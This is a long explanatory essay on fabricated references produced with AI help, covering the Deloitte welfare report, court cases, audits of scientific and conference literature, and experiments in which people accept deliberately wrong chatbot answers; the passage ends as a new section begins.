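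In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on automated welfare penalties, for which it had paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, the firm later removed a dozen references to two nonexistent works attributed to the Sydney law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, and two to a nonexistent report attributed to Björn Regnell, a professor in Sweden. It also removed a quotation attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court judgment about an unlawful welfare debt. The judgment has no such paragraphs, and the report misspelled the judge's name.

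Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the same university as Crawford, found the errors. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he noticed the invented Crawford book first, because he had never heard of it and the title sounded preposterous. He considered the false court quotation more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the law. He contacted the press. A deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for its assurance by the end of the day, according to emails the department later released.

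Deloitte published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". The firm did not publicly confirm that the model had invented the references, although that is by far the most likely explanation. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the fee, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The department's page for Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February 2026.

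The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge, who called his colleagues' names "tokens of legitimacy", replied that nobody could trust recommendations when an AI had done the core analysis. The disclosure doesn't establish that the AI did that much, and the consultants had also interviewed staff and examined the department's systems. But if Deloitte could delete 14 references without altering a conclusion, those references had not supported the conclusions.

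### Why courts catch what other readers miss

Courts are an unusually good place to catch fabrications. The other side gains from finding one, which is why the publishers' lawyers went as far as asking a supposed author about an article cited in a footnote. Case citations also give an exact volume and page, so if page 1339 of a volume belongs to a different decision, the cited one isn't there. The nonprofit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. Finally, a named person has signed the filing and can be made to explain it under oath.

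Even so, some fake citations go unnoticed. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, and a busy one may not bother. Getting caught doesn't guarantee that lawyers will be more careful the second time, either. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, recounts how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that had more of them.

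The Deloitte report had an accountable firm behind it but no opponent to check it, and the client seems to have published it without looking up the references. The invented references came to light because the department put the report online and one reader, Rudge, happened to know Crawford's work. If the report had cited an invented book by someone in a field Rudge didn't follow, he might have missed it. Usually nobody is looking for errors in an internal memo or a chatbot's advice to a homeowner, so a lack of known errors there is poor evidence that there are few.

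Organizations can copy some of the courts' safeguards. A department could withhold the final payment until someone outside the consulting firm has opened every source, and it could require a named consultant to certify the sources. A company could assign one employee to try to prove a memo's citations false before the memo reaches the board. That would take a few hours per document, though the employee would have less incentive to find a mistake than Avianca's lawyers did.

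## References to papers that do not exist in the scientific literature

Journals send papers to expert reviewers before publication, but unlike an opposing lawyer, a reviewer gains nothing from proving a reference false. Fabricated references are easier to count in science than elsewhere because scholarly databases list most published papers. In 2026, two research teams used these databases to check millions of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 146,932 nonexistent references entered the literature in 2025, while Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in just over three years of medical papers. Both teams saw a sharp rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

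### Estimating fabrication from missing titles

The audit that Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026 covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), consist mainly of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of biomedical journal articles.

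Badalova and Mayr summarize the method. Software extracted the title of each reference and looked for it in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title with no match might be invented, but it might also belong to an obscure report, or the software might have misread the page. Such failures were common long before chatbots, so the team measured how often they occurred in earlier papers and counted only the increase:

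estimated fabrication rate = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 5% of references had no match in 2021 and 5.4% had none in 2025, for example, the estimated share of fabricated references in 2025 would be 0.4%. About four of every 54 unmatched references would then be fabrications, but the comparison would not show which ones.

The estimated rates for 2025 were 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. PubMed Central alone added nearly 2.5 million open-access papers between January 2023 and February 2026, so the team had to apply rates like these to papers it had not examined to reach 146,932. That total is therefore less precise than its six digits suggest.

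The estimate also assumes that nothing else changed after 2023. If authors began citing more blog posts and software manuals, the unmatched share would rise without any fabrication. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in papers that read as if AI had helped write them, and in arXiv subfields where more authors use language models. Changes in what authors cite are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, although the fields that adopt AI fastest may also cite the most blog posts. The method also undercounts fabricated references, because it treats a real title with invented authors as a match.

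### Confirming fabrications one at a time

In their audit, published in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues started from references that carried an identifier, the number that leads to a paper's database record. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software compared each reference with the record behind its identifier. When the two differed, the software applied several filters and then searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classified the reference as fabricated if the title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed under another identifier. The researchers also used AI to recognize harmless differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated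 references, says analysis* (2026).

The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the share was one in 458, and in early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it reached one in 277, ten times the 2023 level. Tay, a data services librarian in Singapore, explains that the twelvefold rise in many headlines is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

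The system's precision was 91%, so about nine in a hundred of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed.

### Why the two audits disagree

Two audits of PubMed Central give estimates of fabricated references in 2025 that differ by a factor of about 27. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% of references. An average paper in the archive has about 51 references, so that rate comes to nearly 1,400 fabrications per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of that year. The figure of one paper in 458, or 0.22%, can't be compared directly with the 0.27% because it is a share of papers rather than references.

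Much of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz's team could not check. Of the 125.6 million it collected, 28.5 million had no usable identifier. (Practical Neurology says the team needed a PubMed identifier, while Badalova and Mayr say a DOI would also do.) Fabrications are likely to be more common in that group, because a publisher looking for an invented paper's identifier will not find one. Zhao's rate implies roughly 108,000 fabrications in PubMed Central in 2025. If about 1.2% of the references without identifiers were invented, they alone would account for that number. Nobody has tested this, but 1.2% is not absurd.

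The two studies also used different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only after it had failed a series of individual tests. The filters that remove false alarms can also remove some fabrications, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues did not have to prove that any particular reference was fake, so their total may include references whose titles became harder to match after 2023 for other reasons. The true number in PubMed Central is almost certainly much higher than Topaz's count, but whether it is 27 times higher depends on references that only the statistical method has covered.

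Neither audit shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues say the rise could also be due to fraud or to changes in which journals the archive includes.

### One or two invented references per paper

Most affected papers contain very few fabricated references. In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 had one or two. Zhao and colleagues also found that the increase came mainly from papers in which a small share of references had no match.

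A single fake reference in a paper suggests that its author found and removed others, or took only a few references from a chatbot. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models for computer science references, and even the best model invented 14% of them. An author who had that model write a list of 40 references and checked none would end up with five or six fakes. The inference from a single fake weakens as models improve, because a better model might invent only one reference in a list that nobody checked.

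A low number of fake references per paper doesn't rule out fraud either. Topaz's team noticed that the same two people were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, which together contained 15 fabricated references. The team considered this consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Its papers would look much like those of a careless but honest author. The most extreme case CIDRAP describes, a 2025 article on a type of urinary surgery, is easier to judge. Of the 30 references the team checked, 18 were invented, and all 18 named real urologists.

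Some authors pick up an invented reference without using a chatbot. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a nonexistent paper about attacks on language models. It had its own entry in Google Scholar, and at least one real paper cited it. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known machine learning paper in 16 conference papers and traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. An author who looks up a fake title may therefore find it in a database, so opening the paper itself is a safer check.

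### What gets past moderators and reviewers

arXiv's moderators screen manuscripts before posting them. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 that the moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references got through, because the moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the other 21% by accident, when they turned a manuscript away for some other fault.

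To see whether journals do better, the team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the nonexistent references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. This suggests that journals correct few of these references in the papers they accept. The figure doesn't measure how many bad papers journals keep out, because the sample excludes preprints that no journal published, some of which reviewers may have rejected.

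Weak evidence suggests that reviewers keep some references to nonexistent papers out of accepted work. Software by Sakai and colleagues flagged at least one reference in 30% of the public drafts submitted to computational linguistics conferences in February 2025 and 24% of those from May, compared with 18% of the papers accepted that year. However, most flags are false alarms, and only about one draft in six was public.

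The median paper in Sakai's collection cites 39 works, so checking every reference would take a reviewer more than three hours at five minutes each. A volunteer might reasonably spend that time on the experiments instead. In Xu's survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of 94 respondents, 39 admitted pasting ready-made reference entries into their own papers without checking them. More than nine in ten said accuracy was the authors' responsibility. The survey is small, and the real habits may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence.

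Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of Topaz's audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Many publishers may not have known about the fabricated references.

### Counts from computer science conferences

Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They found 20 papers with fabricated references in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, 3.7% of papers had them. The researchers checked only some of the references and stopped at the first fake in each paper, so the true numbers are probably higher.

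The 100 fabricated references that Ansari classified come from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. GPTZero sells software that detects such references, so it has an interest in finding many, but it published every example with an explanation that readers can check. It found the 100 in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned (the number is 51 in one place on the page).

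*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate for the same conference, with at least two likely fabrications in about one paper in twenty. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) applies a stricter test to research on teaching computing. A reference counted only if repeated searches failed to find the work and some detail was provably false, such as an impossible page range. The paper reports 3 such references at the field's largest American symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

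| Source | Conference papers | What makes a paper count | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | At least one fabrication after a manual search | 2.6% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least one fabrication after a staff check | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least two likely fabrications | About 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | At least one untraceable or seriously wrong title | 1.6% |
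| Denny and colleagues | Computing education symposium, 2026 | At least one provably false reference | 2.3% |

The two NeurIPS figures are hard to reconcile, since requiring two fabrications should produce a lower share than requiring one. Russinovich and colleagues also count real titles with substantially wrong author lists, and count likely cases rather than confirmed ones. GPTZero reported finding hundreds of fabrications but listed only the 100 it had confirmed. The true share is probably between the two figures.

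Xu's figures show why an audit needs a baseline. An average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, and the rate barely changed in the first two years after ChatGPT's release before rising to 1.61% in 2025. More than half of the 2025 cases could therefore be the kind of mistake people were already making.

### What detection tools can and cannot do

Searching databases for thousands of titles is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper. At that rate, scanning all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $900. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another leading AI conference, has hired GPTZero to check submissions during review. Badalova and Mayr note that organizers of the 2026 ACL conference checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 that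 reviewers had approved.

Deciding which flags are right takes more work. Xu's software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, so seven in ten flags were false alarms. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match, they found that the most common cause was an error in the publisher's own database, where the names differed from the correct ones in the printed papers.

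An audit can be badly wrong if nobody checks its results by hand. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects his own earlier claim that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. His software had misread identifiers in the PDF files and had extracted no references from 16 of the papers. When he repeated the audit using the authors' source files, he found that none of the 939 references he had called phantoms were fabricated. He did find 13 other fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%), nine of them in papers that the first version had failed to read. Nine of the 13 were hybrids that attached invented authors to the subject of a real work, and an automatic comparison of author names caught only two of these hybrids.

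Asking a chatbot to check references has not solved the problem. In a test reported by The Decoder, commercial models such as GPT-5.2, since superseded, caught many fake references but also flagged nearly half of the real ones.

False alarms matter so much because fabrications are rare. At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, 10,000 references would include about 27 fakes. A tool with RefChecker's error rates in Badalova and Mayr's test would flag about 26 of them, along with some 5,000 genuine references, so fewer than one flag in 190 would be correct. Yet Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, usually classified less than 1% of references as fabricated in their own audit. The results probably differ because of what counted as an alarm. Russinovich and colleagues ignored wrong years and venues and searched the web again before classifying a reference as fabricated, whereas Badalova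 and Mayr's test included smaller faults.

Papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain a real fabrication. Only 5% of papers with one reference flagged by Sakai's software contained one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flags. Scanning errors seldom affect four references in the same bibliography. Checking only papers with three or more flags would reduce an organizer's workload from 2,950 papers to 168, but would miss two-thirds of the papers with fabrications.

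An author can avoid much of this trouble by running a tool before submission that checks whether the cited works exist. The author knows the works and can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while a stranger has to search for them. But even a perfect tool would not catch a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

### What a fake reference proves about the rest of a paper

After GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference, as Anthropic's lawyer did with a link. Jessica (2026) quotes and disagrees with the board's statement in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, though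 she knows the mistake can happen innocently. Shortly before a deadline, a friend of hers gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author alongside famous researchers.

Jessica thinks the innocent cause makes no difference. She argues that references are part of a paper's evidence, and that nobody would excuse invented experimental results because the rest of the paper was sound. Machine learning researchers know that models invent references, so she thinks those who leave no time to check care too little about getting facts right. She also worries that a lenient statement tempts authors to keep taking the risk.

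The board is right that a fake reference does not invalidate a proof, and that anyone can rerun an experiment if the code is available. But Jessica is right that most readers will not check the proof or rerun the experiment. They trust that the authors were careful with steps nobody else can see, and a fake reference is evidence that the authors were careless with at least one. Zhao's finding that rejected manuscripts had more fabrications fits this, since arXiv's moderators were mostly looking for other faults.

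How much a fake reference matters depends on what it supports. In an experimental paper, it may only support an introductory sentence that the results don't depend on. In a review article, the references are the evidence. Topaz's team found 16.7 fabrications per 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, though some of the difference may be because reviews usually have longer reference lists. The University of Eastern Finland warns that some of the invented medical references have appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care. However, a nonexistent trial has no results to pool, so a reference to one is more likely to support a background statement than to change a calculated treatment effect.

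The claim attached to a fake reference may still be true, but the reference gives the reader no evidence for it. A fake reference also doesn't prove that the author used AI, because it may have come from a contaminated database. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose automatic penalties and would usually ask for a correction when a paper has only a few fake references. According to GPTZero, NeurIPS policy treats fabricated references as grounds for rejection. Asking authors to produce every cited work would be a reasonable compromise, since an honest author can do that quickly.

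Such a request might also expose errors that no database search can find. Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in papers with fabrications tended to credit more prominent authors than the references in similar papers without fabrications. The invented references had the same tendency. This suggests that a model also chose some of the genuine references, and that the people who cited them may not have read them.

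## Experiments in which the chatbot is secretly wrong

Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong answers by deciding in advance which answers will be wrong. Court records and corrected articles can't reveal this rate. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school, reports three preregistered experiments that used this method. They included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each of which was one person's attempt at one puzzle.

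Each participant tried to solve seven short reasoning puzzles. Most had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a window on the same screen, and could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or a wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Nobody told the participants that about half of its answers were wrong.

### The arithmetic needed to override an answer

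The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blog post about the puzzle, quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who explained that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents.

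Suppose the chatbot also answers 10 cents. A user can test that by working out the price of the bat, which would be $1.10, and adding the two. The total is $1.20, so the chatbot is wrong. Finding the right answer takes one more step. If the ball costs x dollars, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05

Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles because many people have seen the originals, but they kept each puzzle's tempting wrong answer. Participants had everything they needed to check the answers on the screen, whereas checking an invented court case requires a legal database. Shaw says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that people could verify the answers fairly easily if they took a moment.

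### How often people followed the chatbot

The first experiment took place in person, with 359 people working in private cubicles. Of these, 238 had access to a chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it would be right and 52.8% of those where it would be wrong. After consulting it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they overrode wrong answers 20.2% of the time.

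The 79.8% excludes puzzles that people tackled without asking the chatbot. With those included, participants asked the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to give one.

The chatbot didn't cause all of these mistakes. People without it solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, and their usual mistake was the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. Someone who already thinks the answer is "10 cents" and then gets "10 cents" from the chatbot counts as having followed it, but would have been wrong anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without access is a better measure of the damage. Across all puzzles, whether or not they consulted the chatbot, people with access solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access therefore raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract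 says 15).

If the chatbot affected accuracy only on the 53% of puzzles where people consulted it, the overall drop of 14 points means accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. By this estimate, about a third of the wrong answers that people adopted replaced a right answer they would have found alone, and the rest replaced another wrong answer.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without access. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since people with access got 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for those without, but confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy. People who had seen more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every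 puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

### Why the paper reports both 80% and 73%

Across all the paper's experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw. This is lower than the 79.8% because it includes people who worked under different conditions. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

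| Experiment and group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First, in person | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the approximate number of trials in each group, is 73%. The group with a bonus and feedback accounts for much of the difference between 73% and 80%, so 80% is the better figure for people with no special reason to be careful.

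People with the 30-second limit followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Perhaps a wrong answer was easier to accept in a hurry because it matched their own first guess. Time pressure had no clear effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones, but it made their accuracy depend heavily on whether the chatbot was right. Among people with the time limit who consulted it at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 34% among those who used it once or not at all.

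### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own intuition and deliberation. Shaw told Time (2026) that surrender occurs at the point where "you're just following". Shaw and Nave contrast it with cognitive offloading, the ordinary delegation of a task to a tool. A shopkeeper who adds up receipts on a calculator has offloaded the arithmetic, but still decides what to add and would notice an absurd total. If the shopkeeper asks a chatbot whether the business can afford a second shop, and signs the lease because it answered yes, they have surrendered the judgment as well.

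The definition concerns a person's thinking, which the experiments did not observe, so Shaw and Nave classified participants by their answers. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted giving its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it for the correct answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

This classification is rough. A participant who thought for two minutes and still arrived at 10 cents would count as having surrendered. One who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone would count as having offloaded, despite delegating nothing. People who accepted a right answer without thinking aren't counted. The experiments establish overreliance, and surrender is a plausible explanation for much of it, especially since many more people rejected wrong answers once they had a reason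 to try.

Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrender makes sense when the AI is right, as it often is, and that people can then get more done. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw says he would not want surrender in education or health care.

### What payment and feedback changed

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Their override rate was 42.3%, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious.

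Yet a wrong chatbot harmed the motivated participants at least as much as the others. The experiment included one puzzle per person without the chatbot, which provides a comparison:

| Share of puzzles solved | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The chatbot's errors lowered accuracy by 12 points in the first group and 19 in the second. The motivated participants could solve more puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose. The difference between 12 and 19 may be chance, since the top row covers only one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made the errors harmless.

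Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides evidence on feedback. When participants learned the true answers, they adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to how good it was. When they didn't, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the chatbot changed people's minds 44% of the time even when they were very confident of their own answer. When feedback showed that the chatbot was consistently unhelpful, reliance fell to 21%, about the rate expected by chance.

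Outside a laboratory, feedback this quick is unusual, and a homeowner who wrongly turns down a contractor may get none at all.

### A chatbot that was almost always wrong

One could object that Shaw and Nave's participants were right to defer. Copying every answer from a chatbot that is right half the time gives a score of about 50%, which is better than the 45.8% that people achieved alone. If r is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, their expected accuracy is

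31.5% + 39.5% × r

This exceeds 45.8% whenever r is above 0.36, so access to a chatbot that was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time would still not have harmed these participants on average.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) designed a study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, to remove this benefit. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write such details down, so models trained on text often get them wrong. The team used Step 3.5 Flash, which failed almost every time, and did not tell participants the model's name. In all but the first experiment, participants saw answers the model had generated earlier. The uniform is white and red, but participants might read that it was blue, bright yellow, or white with dark blue trim.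 They could always write "I don't know".

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the three main results together, but they come from different parts of the study:

| Result, with no money at stake | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Last three experiments combined |
| "I don't know" and similar answers | 44% | 3% | Second experiment |
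| Confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | Third experiment |

"I don't know" answers fell most in the second experiment, but they also fell in the other four. In those four, participants answered "I don't know" between 17% and 36% of the time without AI, and between 1% and 6% of the time with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI Overview does, and 7% of the participants' answers were correct. A participant who copied all 18 prepared answers would have scored about the same, between 6% and 11%, because one was right by the team's own marking (a green turtle) and one was half right (the white uniform with blue trim).

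Deferring to this model reduced accuracy by two-thirds, so it was not an efficient division of labor. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that the people with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. Some of them must therefore have abandoned an answer they knew or could have guessed, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, these incentives made them consult it less often, down from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. Their accuracy also rose, for example from 11% to 16% in the fourth experiment. But in that experiment only 8% of their answers were "I don't know", compared with 41% among people who had the same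 incentives and no AI. Under the payment rule, the average participant stood to lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

The team suggests that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that participants mistakenly trusted the AI. Under this payment rule, as under a test that deducts one point per error, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. Participants with access to the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, so answering was the right choice given what they believed. The team acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish trust from a lower threshold.

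### Whether the trust was reasonable

Using a model that is almost always wrong proves that deference did harm, but not that participants should have known the model was unreliable. They had no feedback and no record of its past answers, and in most people's experience chatbots get simple factual questions right. When the researchers put the six questions to three leading models of July 2026, all three failed on the hardest, about a character's car, but were often right on the others. A participant who expected an ordinary commercial chatbot was wrong about the product but not necessarily careless.

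People seem to arrive already trusting the chatbot. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, reliance on the chatbot was 83% on the first trial. People trusted human advisers less. Even those who got helpful advice from another person were harder to persuade than those whose chatbot gave both good and bad advice.

This defense works better for the film questions than for the puzzles. Somebody who has forgotten the color of a football shirt can't check the answer from memory, but anyone can add the price of a bat to the price of a ball. Still, skipping the addition can be sensible. If it takes ten seconds and the participant values their time at $12 an hour, checking costs about 3 cents. It earns nothing when there is no bonus. With a 20-cent bonus, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 17%, assuming that it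 always leads to the right answer. Few people would expect ChatGPT to fail that often on a simple sum.

By the same calculation, the group with feedback is harder to excuse. Feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was wrong about half the time, at which point a check would have been worth three times its cost. Yet they adopted 58% of the wrong answers they saw. Some may not yet have caught the chatbot in an error, since there were only seven puzzles. Others couldn't have found the right answer anyway, since people with the same incentives failed 36% of the puzzles without a chatbot. These reasons probably explain much of the 58%, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

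### Small stakes, paid volunteers and tempting puzzles

Participants in these experiments didn't risk losing a customer or a law license. Even a few cents made people more careful, so larger stakes would presumably help more, and how often people with no bonus overrode the chatbot probably understates how careful a professional would be. Those few cents were less trivial than they look, though, because the film study's basic fee was only 30 pence. And Schwartz and Rosenbaum had a great deal to lose but still relied on invented material.

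*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes something similar among software engineering students who had real work to deliver. Some handed decisions to AI when they felt unprepared. Unfamiliar tools and pressure to deliver made this more likely. Others never did, or later took the decisions back. Such accounts are evidence that surrender happens when the work matters, but they can't establish how often.

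Many of the participants were online volunteers who take surveys for small payments, so they had a reason to save time by copying the chatbot's answers. Haste can't be the main explanation for the puzzle results, because people followed wrong answers about as often in the in-person experiment (79.8%) as in the no-bonus group of the third experiment, which was entirely online (80.0%). The film study had no in-person version, so haste may account for more of its results.

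A more serious limitation is that the puzzles were designed to mislead. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give, so the rate at which they followed it looks worse than it would with an arbitrary error. That inclination can't explain why their accuracy fell below that of people without a chatbot, who shared it. Accuracy also fell on the film questions, which have no such trap.

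*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found a similar result in a third kind of task, choosing between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a stake in the outcome did not weaken its influence. Paid human advisers were also persuasive, but significantly less so.

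### Applying the results to real chatbots

No commercial chatbot gives wrong answers to half of all simple puzzles. If the chatbot was right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy according to the formula would be 69%, far above the 46% they achieved alone. If each error did as much harm as each right answer did good, such a chatbot would be worth using even for someone who never questioned it.

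The 69% figure is based on the assumption that people would still reject a fifth of the wrong answers if errors were rare. They might reject fewer, because they would have less reason to look for errors. An experiment with recruiters suggests that people make less effort when they believe their AI is better. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

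People can also do worse by trusting advice too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarizes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgment, even after the researchers told them how good they and their adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the adviser was most skilled. Shaw and Nave's first experiment found a similar loss. On puzzles where the chatbot would have given the right answer, people left it unopened 46% of the time. They solved 71% of all such puzzles, but would have solved 100% by copying its answers.

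Neither team recorded whether people checked the AI's answer against another source. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't track whether people who rejected an answer had looked it up.

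## An experiment that recorded who checks the chatbot

The fact that someone accepted a wrong answer doesn't show whether they looked anything up first. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) could check this in *The Decision to Verify* because their 199 participants had installed a browser extension that logged the pages they opened.

### Six questions with misleading sources

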